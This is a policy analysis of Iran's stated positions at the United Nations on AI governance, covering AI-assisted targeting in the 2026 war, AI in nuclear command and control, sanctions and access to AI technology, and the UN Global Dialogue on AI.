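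The suggestion that humanitarian law might have to wait also faces a strong legal objection. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that this law applies to all kinds of weapons, including future ones. Software that recommends targets may not be a weapon, but the attack that follows still has to comply with the law. Iran could answer the objection by saying that existing law binds every attack and that a treaty should add to it, which would be consistent with its stated wish for binding rules.

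### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war

Klare reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. Maven is an AI-enabled system that helps soldiers find and strike targets and helps commanders approve the strikes. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says only that the US military was "reportedly" using Maven for targeting information and that it was unclear exactly how.

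The evidence about Israel is less direct. Peter Asaro, a vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, thought it likely that both countries had used AI to identify targets, according to an AFP story in Malay Mail (2026). He inferred this from the large number of targets and what seemed to be a very short planning phase. His inference is plausible, but planners could also have built a long target list over many years without AI. Asaro's main question was how far people had reviewed each target and verified that attacking it was legal.

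These reports gave Iran an obvious example to use at the United Nations, but no Iranian statement to a UN body about AI-assisted targeting in the war has been confirmed. This is weak evidence that Iran stayed silent, because it could easily have included a few sentences about AI in a longer letter or speech about the war.

Iran's clearest opportunity to state its position was the three-day meeting on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, the first of its kind under UN auspices. All UN members could take part fully, so Iran was free of the limits it faces as an observer in the talks on autonomous weapons. Klare's account of the meeting does not mention Iran, and whether Iran attended is unconfirmed. The United States stayed away. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus. South Korea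 proposed that governments consider follow-up steps for the General Assembly to discuss in the autumn.

On the eve of the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states put rules and safeguards in place. Such a moratorium would give "peaceful application" a concrete meaning. It would restrict the kind of system the United States reportedly used against Iran, and any that Iran might want. Iran is not confirmed to have supported the moratorium.

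### Nuclear command

Iran was much more positive about the 2025 resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Mexico introduced the draft on 30 October and stressed that it created no new mechanism and had no cost for the UN budget, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Four days later, Iran said it had "supported" the draft, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The available voting record is incomplete, but Iran was explaining its position after the vote, so this almost certainly means it voted yes in committee. It probably also voted yes in the Assembly, but that vote is still unconfirmed.

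Iran called the UN General Assembly's draft *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) an urgent step towards transparency and accountability about how nuclear-armed states manage their arsenals. It praised Mexico for stressing the need for "meaningful human control over nuclear decision-making" and said states must never delegate such decisions to autonomous systems. It also insisted that reducing risks cannot replace disarmament. This view is consistent with the draft's opening paragraph, which describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use.

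Here Iran accepted wording that lacks an agreed definition, which it rejects elsewhere. States have not agreed on what "meaningful human control" means, and the Assembly's central demand was for "human control and oversight", without "meaningful". Switzerland voted yes but said the text did not address what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field. India agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but abstained, partly because states lack a common understanding of the concepts.

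One explanation is that "human control" sets a clearer minimum than "responsible", because it means a machine must not make the decision to launch. Iran's long-standing support for nuclear disarmament also gave it a reason to vote yes. But the demand applies to states that have nuclear weapons, and Iran says it has none and wants none. Supporting the demand therefore placed no limits on Iran's own forces, which rules on conventional military AI might do.

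## Access to technology, sanctions and who governs AI

Iran argues that a few countries are keeping advanced technology to themselves, and that rules agreed by all states at the United Nations would stop them from doing so with AI. Many developing countries hold a similar view. Iran also complains about sanctions, but there is no confirmed case of it telling any UN body directly that sanctions deny it AI. That claim has to be inferred from statements on different subjects.

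### The argument in four steps

1. Every state has a right to new technology. When Iran explained its abstention on military AI in November 2025, it reaffirmed "the inalienable right of all States to develop and use emerging technologies", according to UN Transcripts.
2. A few countries must not monopolize such technology. Iran said this in the same sentence.
3. Sanctions obstruct the right. Iran's ambassador in Geneva, Bahreini (2025), in *Statement before the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, called "illegal sanctions and Unilateral Coercive Measures" major obstacles to peaceful cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention. The second term means sanctions that states impose without a Security Council decision.
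4. Only inclusive UN rules can keep the gap from widening. In its written views on military AI, the Islamic Republic of Iran said the digital divide must not "evolve into an AI Divide", and that only a consensus-based UN framework could guarantee that every country has a say.

Iran connects the right, the monopoly and the divide to AI, but it connects sanctions only to science and technology in general. Bahreini did not mention AI, and Iran did not mention sanctions in its written views on AI. The omission from the written views may be deliberate, because the Assembly had asked about military AI, and saying that sanctions prevent Iran from obtaining it would give other states a reason to maintain them. The omission may also mean little, since Iran complains about sanctions in many other forums.

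The phrase "inalienable right" comes from Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran has long cited to defend its uranium enrichment. The treaty limits the right to peaceful uses of nuclear energy by parties that keep their non-proliferation commitments. In its November speech, Iran claimed the right for all states and all emerging technologies without either condition, even though it was discussing military AI. There is no global treaty on AI that could establish such a right.

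The complaint about monopoly has more support. In September 2025 the computer scientist Yejin Choi told the Security Council that a handful of companies in just a few countries build the most advanced models, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. Lifting every sanction would help Iran but leave most of the AI divide in place, because most African countries face no sanctions like those on Iran and much of the divide must have other causes, such as the cost of data centres and electricity.

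It is also unclear how UN rules would close the gap. The Maldives made a more practical proposal in the same debate, a "global window" through which small island states could get computing power, safe models and cheap finance. Iran said in its written views that a UN framework would foster "equitable AI development for all", but it did not explain how and proposed no fund, shared computing or technology transfer scheme.

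In 2026 Iran's language became more political. In September, *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported this warning, which apparently came from the science minister. It is unclear who the dictators would be. Two months later, Press TV's *Iran warns against weaponization of AI* (2026) reported that Gholamhossein Darzi, an Iranian ambassador to the UN, had said technology must serve peaceful purposes and not "aggression, domination or violations of state sovereignty". He linked this to the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. He may have been addressing a UN body, though this is unconfirmed. If so, it would be a rare Iranian statement there about AI in the war.

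### The chemical weapons treaty as an example

Iran came closest to a legal argument about access to AI in late 2024, at the twenty-ninth annual conference of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iran said that any discussion of how AI affects the treaty must take account of all its provisions, "including Articles X and XI".

Under Article X, each party may develop and acquire defences against chemical weapons, such as detectors, masks and antidotes, and the parties agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information about them. A party that is attacked or threatened with chemical weapons can request help through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. The article matters to Iran because Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against it in the 1980s. Iran told the conference that AI could improve protection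 and the treatment of victims.

Article XI covers trade and economic development. The parties agree to facilitate the exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. They also agree not to keep restrictions on one another that conflict with their treaty obligations and would impede trade or the spread of knowledge "in the field of chemistry".

Iran's main demand closely follows that last commitment. Iran said that no agreement on AI should impose restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under the Convention" or impede trade and the exchange of scientific information. But it left out the words "in the field of chemistry", so the demand could cover almost any computer.

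Iran could reasonably cite Article X if an Iranian hospital wanted software that helps doctors treat nerve agent poisoning. It could cite Article XI if a university wanted a model for designing fertilizers. A data centre full of general-purpose processors would be hard to bring under either article, because chemistry would probably be a small part of its work. Even for chemistry software, a supplier might have a security reason to refuse, since a program that predicts which molecules are poisonous can help a chemist find them as well as avoid them.

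In this statement, Iran mentioned restrictions on trade, by which it probably meant sanctions, though it did not name them. It also said that parties with scientific knowledge and money have "a special responsibility". That remark is closer to a request for help than anything in Iran's written views on military AI.

### A right to develop or a right to receive

Speaking also for Britain and the United States, France told the First Committee on 6 November 2025 that none of the three main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons entitles a state "to obtain such technologies or materials from other States". It added that states must exercise their treaty rights in line with their non-proliferation obligations. France was speaking about an Indian draft on science and technology in disarmament, not replying to Iran, which spoke later that morning.

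The three governments are right that no article obliges a particular supplier to sell a particular item. But their statement did not mention that all three treaties commit the parties to facilitate peaceful exchange. Iran can therefore plausibly object when another party refuses all trade in peaceful chemistry or biology without a security reason. It has a much weaker case for demanding AI chips, which none of these treaties covers as such.

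Iran also supports denying technology to others. In the speech that condemned sanctions, Bahreini said that parties to the biological weapons treaty should not transfer biological agents, equipment or related technologies to states outside it. He clearly had Israel in mind, though he did not name it in that passage. He also wanted a future binding instrument to regulate "multilateral and agreed export controls". Iran therefore seems to accept controls agreed by the members of a treaty but not those imposed by individual states. That principle is reasonable but hard to reconcile with an "inalienable" right of all states.

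### Which sanctions apply in late 2026

Iran's term "unilateral" fits sanctions that individual governments and the European Union impose on their own authority. The United States has for decades barred its companies from exporting most goods, technology and services to Iran, and some of its rules extend to foreign products made with American technology. In July, IntelliNews' *Iran, Russia discuss cybersecurity cooperation at AI governance summit* (2026) described Iran as under heavy Western sanctions. In November, Pourmohsen's *Iran acquires oil facilities in China to bypass US sanctions* (2026) reported that Iran was using Chinese terminals to keep sanctioned tankers operating. It is unconfirmed whether the United States changed its technology rules during 2026.

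Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, told the Security Council in 2023 that such measures have no legal basis and violate the UN Charter, according to IRNA's *Iran urges Security Council to refrain from weaponizing sanctions* (2023). The law does not clearly support so broad a claim. The Charter does not expressly forbid states from restricting their own trade, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention. A particular treaty may still limit what states can restrict, so Iran's treaty arguments are more promising than its general one.

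Governments disagree about whether the Security Council's multilateral sanctions on Iran are still in force. In resolution 2231 (2015), the Council endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran and lifted earlier sanctions, but included a "snapback" procedure to restore them if Iran seriously broke its commitments. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and they say the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran International reported that month that Iran's foreign ministry had called the attempt to revive "terminated resolutions" unlawful and unjustified.

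The dispute continued into 2026. Russia told the Council that the measures in resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions committee's return was only "purported", according to a United Nations transcript. According to another transcript, Britain defended the snapback by citing Iran's "significant non-performance" and more than 60 reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency over six years. Iran's defenders can point out that the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions before Iran began exceeding the deal's limits.

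The Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to hold one of these meetings, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. China and Russia voted against. The vote shows how most members regard the subject, but it was procedural, so permanent members could not veto it and it does not settle whether the sanctions are legally in force. Iravani said a Council meeting on the subject "had no legal basis" and thanked Russia and China for their stance, according to the United Nations' *Comments to the media by Amir Saeid Iravani*.

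National measures probably affect Iran's access to AI more than the Security Council's sanctions do. The Council's sanctions target nuclear and missile technology, arms, and listed people and companies. They include no general ban on AI chips or software, although they would cover a processor meant for a missile programme. The American embargo also covers ordinary commercial technology. Washington restricts electronics for military reasons too, and in 2023 it tightened its export rules because of Iran's drones. In the Council's AI debate, Ukraine warned that Russia might share with Iran what it has learned from using AI on the battlefield.

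### What sanctions deny Iran

The effect is clearest with chips. American law bars Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, from selling to Iran without a licence. The Dominican Republic announced in October 2025 that it had signed an agreement with Nvidia for a centre that would train people and support applied research, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025). Iran can try to buy through intermediaries, and investigators have found Western electronics in its drones, so the controls don't block everything. But a few drone components are much easier to smuggle than the thousands of processors in a large data centre. The number of advanced AI chips Iran has obtained is unconfirmed.

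US sanctions have also disrupted Iranians' access to online services. In 2019 GitHub, an American platform for sharing code, restricted Iranian users' accounts. It restored full service in 2021 after obtaining a licence from the US government. The US government has also exempted some communication services, and cloud services that support them, from sanctions, but these exemptions do not give Iranians open access to American computing power.

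In 2006 the Security Council called on states to prevent specialized teaching of Iranians in subjects that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or missiles. That call ended in January 2016 under resolution 2231, and whether it applies again depends on the disputed snapback. Cautious universities might extend such a restriction to advanced computing, but how often they do so is unconfirmed.

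Sanctions almost certainly make AI more expensive and harder to obtain in Iran, but it is unclear how much of Iran's lag they explain. Iran's government has also restricted access, for example by cutting off most of the country's internet during the June 2025 war.

### The Assembly's civilian AI texts

The General Assembly has dealt with Iran's concerns about access mainly in texts on civilian AI. It adopted these without a vote:

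| Date | Text | Subject | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 78/265, led by the United States | Safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Unconfirmed |
| July 2024 | 78/311, led by China | Help for developing countries in building AI capacity | Unconfirmed |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Digital cooperation, including AI governance | Backed a Russian amendment to the wider package |
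| August 2025 | 79/325 | A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | Unconfirmed |

Whether Iran sponsored any of these texts is unconfirmed. If Iran said nothing when the Assembly adopted them, its silence would not be an endorsement, because a government that dislikes a text may still not ask for a vote it expects to lose. China's resolution is the closest to Iran's argument, since it focuses on helping countries that lack AI capacity.

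The best evidence of an Iranian reservation concerns the Compact, which the Assembly adopted as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. Iran was among the few states that supported the amendment, which the Assembly decided not to consider by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The amendment did not mention AI, so Iran's support for it does not show that Iran objected to the Compact's AI provisions, though it is consistent with Iran's insistence that governments must keep the authority to regulate AI.

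### The Security Council and the Global Dialogue

Iran does not appear to have spoken in the Security Council's AI debate of September 2025, in which about 80 states and observers took part. It is not among the speakers in the UN's account of the opening session, or in the UN's *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council* and *(Resumption 2) Open debate of the Security Council*, the second of which covers the final session to the end of the speakers' list. Whether Iran submitted a written statement is unconfirmed. The debate opened on 24 September, days before the snapback deadline, so Iran's diplomats may have been focused on that.

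Other governments made many of the same arguments as Iran. Venezuela said that international cooperation on AI should leave no room for "so-called sanctions" and should include technology transfer. Belarus accused the West of drawing a "silicon curtain" to keep other countries out of AI. Costa Rica, Indonesia and Kenya also called for wider access, but without blaming sanctions. Iran therefore has many potential allies on access to AI, but probably fewer on sanctions. The United States rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies, a position it repeated in the First Committee that autumn.

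The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, satisfies part of Iran's demand. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a release from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. More than 170 countries took part, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. But the United Nations (2026) describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share best practices, with companies and other groups present. Iran wants states to go much further and negotiate binding rules.

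Iran sent a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Mohsen Sadr, but there is no confirmed text of an Iranian speech. IntelliNews reported that he discussed AI, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity with a Russian deputy minister, and proposed a joint technology zone to Pakistan's technology minister, who welcomed the idea. He also met officials from Oman and Iraq. Such partnerships could give Iran some technology long before states agree on any UN rules, although Western export controls also limit Russia's access to advanced chips.
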